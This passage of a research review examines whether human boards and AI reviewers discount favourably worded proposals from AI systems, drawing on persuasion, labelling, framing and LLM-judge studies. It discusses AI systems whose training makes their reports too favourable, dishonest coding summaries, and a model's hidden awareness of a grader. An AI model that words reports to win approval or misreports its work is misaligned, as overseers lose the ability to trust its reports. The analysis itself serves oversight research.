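People seem less likely to suspect selfishness in an AI agent than in a person. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek studied this in *Bad News?* (2023) by comparing how consumers respond to the same kinds of offer from an AI agent and from a human. When an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more likely to accept it from the AI agent, and more satisfied. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to the human.

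Consumers inferred weaker intentions behind the AI agent's offers, which explained both results. *Bad News?* reports that they did not think the AI agent selfish when an offer favoured the agent's side, or kind when it favoured the customer. In an interview for the University of Kentucky's *AI Bot vs Live Agent*, Garvey said the research began with the question of whether people have a "blind spot" that leads them to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a human.

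The customers may have been right about the agent but wrong about the offer. Software can quote a high price without being greedy, but the company that set the price may be greedy. A customer who considers only the agent's intentions will miss the company's stake.

Two things limit how far these results apply to chatbots today. Garvey and colleagues published their findings in early 2022, before most people had talked to a modern chatbot. They also found that people saw stronger intentions in an AI agent when it was made more humanlike. Current chatbots converse fluently and often have names, so people may be more suspicious of them than of the agents in these studies.

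The research also measured how people respond to offers, not how wording affects them. If a board is more lenient towards an AI system, it may approve more of the system's plans under both frames while the framing effect stays the same. Information leakage suggests that wording should matter less when it comes from a machine, because a speaker without opinions can't reveal any through its choice of words. But Leong's imprecise test found no such weakening when a computer picked the words at random. People who regard the speaker as a machine may therefore stop being suspicious of it but still be just as influenced by its wording.

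### Why a training stake is harder to see than a commission

An approver who thinks the proposer has no stake in approval has no reason to discount its favourable wording. If training has made an AI system promote its proposals, a board that believes the system is neutral will read too much into that wording, and calculating discounts more accurately would not correct the mistake.

An approver who thinks to look for the operator's stake can find it fairly easily. A shopper who knows that the shop profits from warranties can discount the chatbot's advice without believing that the chatbot wants anything. Looking for the operator's stake is less useful to a board whose own company runs the agent. The operator and the approver are then on the same side, so the likely sources of bias are the agent's task and training.

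A task stake is visible in the request, because the agent has stopped and is waiting for an answer, but the request doesn't show a training stake. A manager can declare a commission on a form, since it has an amount and someone who pays it, whereas the board can't inspect the very many separate scores behind the rewards that shaped a model. To measure the tendency in o3, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each version for the coding-style tests alone.

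Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal its stake in approval either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. So a board can't rely on such a system to say whether it is trying to please anyone.

Telling approvers that every AI system has a stake would at least get them to look for one, but it could easily make them too suspicious. Barron and Fries's results implied that suspicion does more harm than good once more than about 40% of advisers with a stake tell the truth. If that rough threshold applied to coding summaries, blanket suspicion would have helped slightly with Sonnet 4.6, whose summaries were honest 35% of the time in Anthropic's test, but done harm with Fable 5, whose summaries were honest 95% of the time.

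## Do people discount persuasion by an AI system when they know its aim?

A company that wants its board to read an AI system's proposals critically can tell the board that an AI wrote them, that the AI is trying to win approval, or who gains if the board approves. Researchers have tested all three disclosures on people talking to chatbots, mostly about politics or shopping. People react very little to learning that they are dealing with an AI, and much more to learning that its aim is to persuade them.

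These experiments measure how much a message changes people's opinions, which is different from a framing effect. A chatbot that argues for a policy usually supplies facts the listener did not know, so some change of opinion is reasonable. If a notice halves the change, that shows people gave the chatbot less weight, but not whether they discounted it by the right amount.

### Knowing that an AI wrote the message

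In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

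Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose 0.1 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, and 1.0 point less than among people who thought a human expert was the author. Neither difference was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the AI label removed at most about 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the average rise.

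About 95% of the participants who saw the label believed it, so they did not overlook it. The label also told some participants something new. In the group without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the others were unsure.

Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and people have since had two more years to form opinions about AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test in July 2026. A week later, a European Union rule came into force that requires chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label added almost nothing to what people knew, because at least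 98% of participants in every group realised they had talked to an AI.

An AI label may make so little difference on average because it gives people reasons both to trust a message and to doubt it. A review of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. But Stanford University (2025) reports a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages they disagreed with if they thought an AI had written them. The participants considered an AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

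*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Many thought the AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in objecting. A board member might likewise object to a flaw in a manager's plan but keep quiet about the same flaw in an AI system's plan, although these studies did not involve plans.

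Not every study of conversations finds this difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o argued against people's own conspiracy beliefs and weakened them, whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an "expert". An AI label alone is therefore probably a poor way to make an approver more critical.

### Knowing that the AI wants to persuade

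A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the AI label and an explanation of the chatbot's purpose. Before the conversation, these participants read that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had been told not to reveal this goal. They could also read the chatbot's instructions. A banner above and below the chat repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

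Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. The shift was smaller on all 60 policies. Participants who knew the aim also reported looking harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and rated it as colder and more manipulative, though they were not detectably angrier.

The result is more striking because everyone in the experiment, including those who saw no notice, had read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. This was a strong clue to the chatbot's aim, but people seem to have made little use of it unless the researchers stated the aim explicitly. A proposal gives a board the same kind of clue by openly asking for approval, and the experiment suggests that stating the proposer's aim may still help.

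Participants learned about the chatbot's aim, methods and secrecy all at once, so we can't tell which made them resist. Few AI systems that write proposals are told to hide their purpose, so a notice about an ordinary proposal would probably have a weaker effect than this one did.

The chatbot also had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not respond to a warning by exaggerating more, as the advisers in the coin-jar and house-price studies did. An AI system with that information might adjust its arguments, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result doesn't show what would happen then.

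A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot about housing or other political issues. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives other than accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This is close to a warning about emphasis framing.

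The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some participants also learned that this particular chatbot had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with a given statement, but this made no significant difference. People can presumably tell which way a chatbot is arguing after a few exchanges, so they only need a reminder to ask why it is arguing that way.

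The 48% figure is less exact than its margin of error suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warning removed about 2 points, and the average change without a warning was between 0.5 and 16 points. Part of that change was not persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. The warning could not have prevented this shift, so it may have removed more than half of the persuasion.

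Participants' trust in AI in general hardly fell, which should somewhat reassure a company that worries about making its staff suspicious of every AI system. However, neither research team tested whether the warned participants became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The participants may not have improved, since the students who corrected for a speaker's influence in the experiments by Petty and colleagues judged the arguments no more carefully.

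### Open and hidden persuasion

Two other experiments from 2026 show how persuasive AI systems can be, but neither isolates the effect of knowing a system's aim.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI systems raised it by about 21 pence.

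Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers varied only the persuader, not what participants knew about it, so the results can't show whether people discount an AI's arguments. They do show how an AI could overwhelm an approver. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' replies. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters.

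People were also bad at noticing when these claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone who can't tell which claims are false can respond to a warning only by trusting all of them less, including the true ones.

The AI systems' effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This does little to protect an approver, who usually decides soon after reading a proposal.

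*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden with open persuasion among 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

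These results don't show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion, because the two groups heard very different amounts of argument. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, which may have happened rarely. The open conversation does show that an argument can change people's views a lot even when its purpose is plain. An AI system that asks for approval is more like the open persuader, because its proposal puts the question directly to the approver.

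### Knowing who gains

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 experiment on whether a shop's chatbot could influence people who knew about the seller's interest. The 528 British participants spent ten minutes asking a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which one they would want to buy. All had read that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

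The researchers told the assistant to favour one of the novels by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying. This is emphasis framing on behalf of someone with a stake. About 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had favoured it instead.

Despite the title, 61% of participants noticed the steering. The assistant still influenced their choices, though apparently less than it influenced the others. The remaining 39% did not notice the steering, even though they had read about the seller's interest and the researchers offered a bonus for a correct answer. People can therefore know that someone has an interest in the outcome and still not recognise how that interest has affected a description.

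Because everyone knew about the seller, the experiment can't show how much this knowledge helped. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to measuring that. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

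| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

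The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

When the chatbot tried to sell the sponsored books instead of just listing them first, the share of people who chose one rose by 34 points, from 26.8% to 61.2%. With the warning and the labels, the rise was 29 points, about 17% smaller. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from zero to about 36%. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the group with labels a few weeks after the group without them, which makes the comparison a little weaker. Still, the labels probably did less than the warnings about political chatbots, which removed about half of the persuasion.

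One reason may be that a "Sponsored" label marks only the product, not the chatbot's argument. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed that some books were sponsored but didn't apply this to the chatbot's advice. Their analysis of the conversations supports this idea. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but choosing a sponsored book was most closely associated with how the chatbots described the other books. They added more caveats to those books or described them only flatly and briefly. Those descriptions had no "Sponsored" label, so nothing prompted readers to doubt them.

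The same could happen when an AI system sets out three options for a board and has a reason to prefer one. If the board knows this, it may read the praise of the favoured option sceptically and still accept two short, lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives. The board would do better to ask what a supporter of each alternative would have written.

The small effect of the labels does not clearly show that shoppers made a mistake. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, and the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other. A shopper who recognised the advertising but still liked the sound of the book lost very little by choosing it. Participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were also about as willing as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead.

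Some participants did change their minds once the researchers explained the whole experiment. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen warnings and labels all along. Some people in that group evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

### From chatbots to favourably worded proposals

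None of these experiments used equivalence frames, such as "succeeds in 90% of cases" and "fails in 10%". A direct test would compare participants' responses to such frames from an AI system that gains from their approval and from a neutral source. The experiment by Werner and colleagues is the closest, since its chatbot used truthful emphasis on behalf of a seller, but it had no neutral source. Predicting from these experiments how an approver would respond to an AI system's choice of wording therefore requires several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

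There is direct evidence, from Ghasemi and colleagues and from the Bonn card game, that people discount frames and defaults chosen by someone whose interests conflict with their own. Applying this to an AI system assumes that people respond to its interests as they would to a person's. The label experiments make this plausible, because people gave the same argument about the same weight whoever they thought had written it. But Garvey and colleagues found that people don't always ascribe selfish motives to an AI agent, and those who don't may never think of its interests unless someone mentions them.

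A further assumption is that a warning would weaken the effect of the wording as well as the arguments. Someone who expects to be persuaded can look for flaws in an argument, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. "Succeeds in 90%" has no such flaw, so it may still appeal to an approver who has rebutted every argument in the proposal.

The warnings also told participants that somebody had deliberately instructed the chatbot to change their opinion, which is easy to understand and to resent. An AI system that describes its plans hopefully because evaluators rewarded hopeful reports has no such instruction. A warning about that system would be something like "training may have made this system's reports too favourable", and the experiments don't show whether people would react to it as strongly.

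Finally, participants read their warning once and then had one conversation, while someone who works with an AI agent may see the same warning hundreds of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the warning's effect could weaken as people get used to it. An approver who has accepted fifty harmless requests under a banner about persuasion has reasonably learned that the banner seldom matters.

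### When an agent asks for permission

AI systems most often seek approval through a brief request in the middle of a task. A coding agent might stop before it runs a command or changes a file, show the user what it intends to do, and wait. The user can usually accept that step, refuse it, or let the agent take all similar steps without asking.

A developer can easily count how many of these requests users accept, but a very high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users believe whatever the agent tells them. A careful user would also accept nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Suppose that 96 out of 100 requests are harmless. A user who spots and refuses the four harmful ones has an acceptance rate of 96%. A user who refuses four requests at random has the same rate but will, on average, let through almost all of the harmful ones.

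The rate is also weak evidence of whether the agent's wording influences users. In an invented example, two users accept a request if they think it is at least 90% likely to be harmless. One trusts the agent's wording as they would a neutral speaker's, and the other ignores it. As in the earlier example of the board, a neutral speaker uses favourable wording for 80% of good options and 30% of bad ones. The agent describes every step favourably.

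| Type of request | Chance that it is harmless, ignoring the wording | Chance after trusting the wording | User who ignores the wording | User who trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit to a file | 0.96 | 0.98 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Deletion of an old database | 0.80 | 0.91 | Refuses | Accepts |

If 98 out of 100 requests are routine edits and two are deletions, the trusting user accepts 100% and the user who ignores the wording accepts 98%. Their acceptance rates are almost the same even though they treat the agent's wording in opposite ways. They differ only on the few doubtful requests, where a mistake may do far more harm than a bad edit.

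Acceptance rates also depend on which requests reach the user. Someone who lets the agent make routine edits without asking will be asked mostly about deletions and other risky steps, so their acceptance rate may fall even though they are no more careful than before. If the agent asks about every trivial step, almost any user will have a high acceptance rate.

Some users probably accept requests without reading them. That can be sensible when a step is easy to undo and checking it takes longer than repairing the damage, but it is dangerous when the step is permanent. These users aren't failing to discount the agent's wording, because they don't read it and would have accepted a blunt description too.

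To learn whether users discount favourable framing, a developer would need to know how often they accept harmful requests in particular, and whether they accept them more often when the agent calls a deletion "cleaning up unused data" than when it writes "permanently deletes 40,000 records".

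## Do AI evaluators discount a proposer's motives better than people do?

A company that can't check every plan by hand can have a second language model review the first one's proposals. The reviewing model doesn't tire or face pressure from a manager in the room. But it learned from human writing and human ratings, so favourable wording may sway it as it sways people. In simple experiments, the better models allow for an adviser's motives much as people do. They do far worse with longer and more realistic material, and favourable wording swayed models more than it swayed cancer specialists who had judged the same medical abstracts.

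### A standard for trusting advice

To tell whether a model discounts correctly, researchers need a standard for how much trust each adviser deserves. Kerem Oktar, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths built one in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). They assume that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

**speaker's reward = λ × benefit to the listener + (1 − λ) × benefit to the speaker**

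where λ is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for a purely altruistic one. The more a recommendation rewards the speaker, the more likely the speaker is to make it. The listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the recommendation to the option's likely quality, as the board did with the suspected promoter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone can recommend one of two credit cards. Card A earns them a bonus worth 1 but does nothing for the listener, and card B earns them nothing but is worth 1 to the listener. A stranger whose weight on the listener's benefit (λ) is 0.1 gets 0.9 from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B, so will probably recommend A. A romantic partner with a λ of 0.9 gets 0.1 from A and 0.9 from B, so will probably recommend B. Praise for card A is therefore much better evidence that the card is good for the listener when it comes from the partner.

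People come close to this standard. In one experiment, 626 American adults considered recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to gain nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Across the 16 combinations, participants' average answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the rational model's predictions. However, every participant saw all 16 combinations, which made the differences in motive easy to notice. Averages can also hide poor judgement by individuals.

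### Simple cases and real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave the same scenarios to ten language models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model rated how benevolent the advisers were, how attractive the bonuses were and how good the recommended option was. The researchers then checked whether these ratings were related as the rational model implies.

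| Language models | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four large models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Three reasoning models, such as o1 | 0.33 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| Three small models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse than the other large models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a correlation of 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received it. A model that reviews plans for a board is likewise helping someone else judge a recommendation.

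A high correlation shows that a model gives more weight to the right advisers than to the wrong ones, but not that it discounts by the right amount. A model that always made half the necessary correction could still have a perfect correlation.

Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments suggests that AI models can discount by the wrong amount. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained, then saw a number from another player with an easier picture. Like people, the models moved their estimates further towards the number when they had "spied" it than when the player had offered it as advice, and further when the players' interests were aligned. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the number, while people moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying.

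Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three large models rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the sponsorship benefited the channel. Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The improvement was significant in eight of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Even with this reminder, the models generally did worse on long segments than on short ones.

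These low figures may not mean the models were gullible. Every segment was a paid promotion, so the motives probably differed less than in the credit card scenarios. A model may therefore reasonably have judged a product by what the segment said about it. People didn't do this task, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

### Recognising bad advice and following it

Newer models also have trouble with advice in realistic tasks. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. In the task most like approving a plan, the model chose which of four proposed changes to a program to accept, and only one fixed a security flaw. In the other tasks, it looked for the best genuine deal among online listings or for a safe download. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and tried either to help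 or to mislead. The tested model was told only that the suggestion came from an outside adviser.

Without advice, the models succeeded in about 71% of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice lowered it to about 31%. The drop from harmful advice was smaller, at 26 points, when the models were choosing between changes to a program.

The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they valued the actions that harmful advisers recommended at −0.47 on average, and those that helpful advisers recommended at 0.54. Similarly, the people at the chocolate table could identify a salesman when asked but otherwise didn't act on that knowledge. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar gap in six models. They reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but accepted them when weighing several sources, even when their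 own reasoning had flagged the fabrication.

Robinson and colleagues warned the models that the advice might be manipulative, which raised success by 18 points when the adviser was harmful but lowered it by 16 when the adviser was helpful. If those averages held elsewhere, the warning would improve overall success only where more than about 46% of advisers were harmful. As with Barron and Fries's investors, suspicion of dishonest advisers also weakened the influence of honest ones.

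A more elaborate method worked better. One query identified the recommended action, another rated that action without seeing the advice, and a third chose an action independently. A statistical rule then combined the results. This gained 36 points with harmful advisers and lost 17 with helpful ones, so it would help overall if more than about a third of advisers were harmful. All these figures come from only 24 tasks. The harmful advisers were also trying to cause a bad decision, which is very different from describing a sound plan as favourably as possible.

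### How wording affects a model's judgement

Other researchers have varied the wording and left out the speaker's motives. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models about 240 invented decisions in medicine, finance, law and careers. One version of a question might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and another a 40% chance of not getting it. The models had to say "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

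The answer changed with the wording in 32% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. When the answer changed, the model was most often uncertain after the favourable wording and said "no" after the unfavourable one. In about 10% of all cases, it said "yes" after the favourable wording and was uncertain after the unfavourable one. A company that treats only "yes" as approval would therefore see an effect much smaller than 32%. The answer changed in 22% of cases for Qwen3-VL-235B, 33% for GPT-5 and 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with the first and last being the extremes. In a smaller test with three models, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of change from 34% to 7%.

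In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave the models risky choices modelled on the disease problem. When the models had no further information, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often if the options were described as losses rather than gains. Among students who had looked at little or no further information, the gap was 19 points. That is not a fair comparison, because the students always saw the questions about gains first, and those questions covered different topics. But the models' gaps are also larger than the 22 points in the meta-analysis of human studies that Kühberger cites.

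After reading up to four cards of information about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the added facts favoured the safe option, so GPT-4.1's smaller gap may not mean it had become less sensitive to wording.

All six models answered without a reasoning stage. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the frame affected conversational models but not reasoning models. The finding for reasoning models may not extend to advice, since GPT-5, which normally reasons before it answers, changed a third of its recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' test. This may be because a model can use arithmetic to check that two gambles are the same, but not to decide whether a 60% chance of success is good enough.

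The clearest comparison with people involves emphasis framing. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models the cancer abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had used with clinicians. Spin had raised the clinicians' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points out of 10, and it raised every model's ratings by more, even when the model was good at detecting spin when asked to look for it.

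Models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had classified 97% of the original abstracts correctly, rated treatments 2.47 points more beneficial when the summary came from an abstract with spin. So a board that reads a model's summary instead of the manager's proposal may still get the manager's emphasis. Yun and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so current ones may do better. They also found that prompts could reduce the effect.

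### Sponsored tags and rewritten descriptions

Shopping agents, which choose products on a user's behalf, are useful evidence because sellers have an obvious stake in what they choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three agents choose among eight products at a time in a mock online shop, and randomly assigned "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" tags to the products. The middle columns of the table show how each tag would change an agent's chance of choosing a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

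| Agent | With "Sponsored" tag | With "Overall Pick" tag | Average gain in market share from a rewritten description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 4.8 points |

The agents penalised sponsorship, as we would expect if they discount a seller's claims, but only slightly. They put much more trust in the platform's endorsement. That may be naive, since many platforms earn commission from sellers and so may have a stake in the sale. The tags were random, so neither contained information about quality in this experiment, but they might in a real shop.

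For the last column, another model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, and was told not to invent features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but some of the others produced large gains. So the agents penalised a label that revealed the seller's interest but, on average, rewarded wording that served it. Salvi and colleagues suspected something similar of human shoppers, who noticed which books were sponsored but did not take this into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Allouah and colleagues did not run their experiment on people or test whether a "Sponsored" tag weakens the effect of a rewritten description.

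Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested an equivalence frame very close to the manager's. Agents chose between two similar products, one with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The researchers raised the price of the first product until agents chose it only half the time. The favourable sentence was worth one of the largest premiums in the study, although the agents could see both versions. Keren's shoppers also preferred the "75% lean" label with both labels in view, but those experiments didn't measure the preference in money.

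### What the evaluator knows about the author

A reviewing model can allow for a proposer's stake only if it is told about it or can infer it. Wu and colleagues' scenarios stated the exact bonus. Yun and colleagues' abstracts omitted the authors' names, and Zhang and colleagues' questions had no interested speaker. None of these experiments varied both the frame and the speaker's stake, so we can't calculate a model's discount from them as we could for players in the cup game.

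Naming the author can also bias an AI evaluator. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models make a total of 192,000 assessments of short texts. The models largely agreed when the texts had no stated source, but this agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the texts to another AI model or to a person of a particular nationality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that authorship labels can bias a model's verdict in either direction.

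However, a company could hide who wrote a plan and still tell the reviewer that the author gains from approval. It is reasonable to expect this to help, because reminders about incentives helped with the YouTube segments, but these studies didn't test it on plans. They also didn't test a proposer whose stake comes from training. A model that can reason about a $100 bonus may not be able to use the information that evaluators once rewarded the proposer for hopeful reports.

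### When the evaluator resembles the proposer

If a proposing model learned from human ratings to write hopefully, the reviewing model may have learned from similar ratings to favour hopeful writing. Wen and colleagues observed part of this effect when a program that imitated human ratings rewarded persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

The evidence on whether models favour their own outputs or those of related models is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. It found that all of them favoured their own outputs, and it found signs of favouritism within the Qwen family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found family bias even after adjusting for answer quality. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' scores with human ones and detected no such preference in any of three families.

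*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) suggests that models may instead prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, using a reviewer model from a different company would not remove the bias. These studies compared whole texts, so it is conjecture that the preference extends to favourable frames such as "succeeds in 90%".

If the same hopeful wording misleads both a human approver and a reviewing model, the second reviewer adds less protection than it appears to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lets through 30% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of bad plans get past both, but if the same wording causes all their mistakes, 30% still do.

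## What helps an approver discount by the right amount?

A remedy for favourable wording has to make a board's approval depend less on how the manager words a plan, without making the board reject good plans. The second requirement is needed because a board that rejected every plan would also show no framing effect. Most experiments have tested only one of the two requirements.

### Stating both sides of every figure

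The simplest remedy is to stop managers from choosing the wording by requiring every report to state both rates, as in "succeeds in 90% of cases and fails in 10%". Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou tested this idea on problems like the disease problem. In the original version, the certain option describes only one side of its outcome, while the gamble states both possible outcomes.

In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou tested 906 people online and 521 students. They compared each of nine pairs of descriptions written in terms of gains with each of nine written in terms of losses, for 81 comparisons. Part of the framing effect came from mismatched descriptions, which mention the good half of an outcome in one frame and the bad half in the other. A considerable effect remained when the descriptions matched.

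Only 97 of those participants had read full descriptions of both options, so *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults.

| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option one-sided, as in the original problem | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
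| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Full descriptions therefore removed about 58% of the effect. DeKay suggests the rest comes from wording, which differs between the two frames even in the full descriptions. "400 people will not be saved" seems to strike people as milder than "no people will be saved". The framing effect was no longer significant in a statistical model that allowed for this difference. If the explanation is right, a board should require "fails in 10%" rather than "does not succeed in 10%", which may sound gentler.

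The experiment also shows how much one-sided descriptions can change people's choices, even when the vocabulary stays the same. Some people read that the certain option would save 200 of 600 lives and that the gamble had a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 11% of them chose the gamble. Others read that the certain option would leave 400 people unsaved and that the gamble had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 62% of them chose the gamble. Some of this 51-point difference may come from reasonable guesses about the outcomes left out. But a manager who gives only the good outcomes of one plan and only the bad outcomes of its rival is doing the same thing, so the rule has to cover the alternatives as well as the plan.

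These experiments can't show whether two-sided descriptions lead to better decisions. Both options save the same number of people on average, so neither choice is a mistake.

### The same plan on a template

A fixed reporting template applies the rule to everything the board needs to know, including facts the manager would prefer to leave out. In 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a template for drug advertisements, a table that showed how people had fared with and without each drug. When asked which of two heartburn drugs they would take, 68% of those who saw the tables chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print. The template therefore helped people accept a good option. However, the tables contained figures the small print lacked, so the benefit may have come from the extra information and not from neutral wording.

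An invented example shows what a template changes. A manager wants the board of a delivery company to buy a new routing system, and writes:

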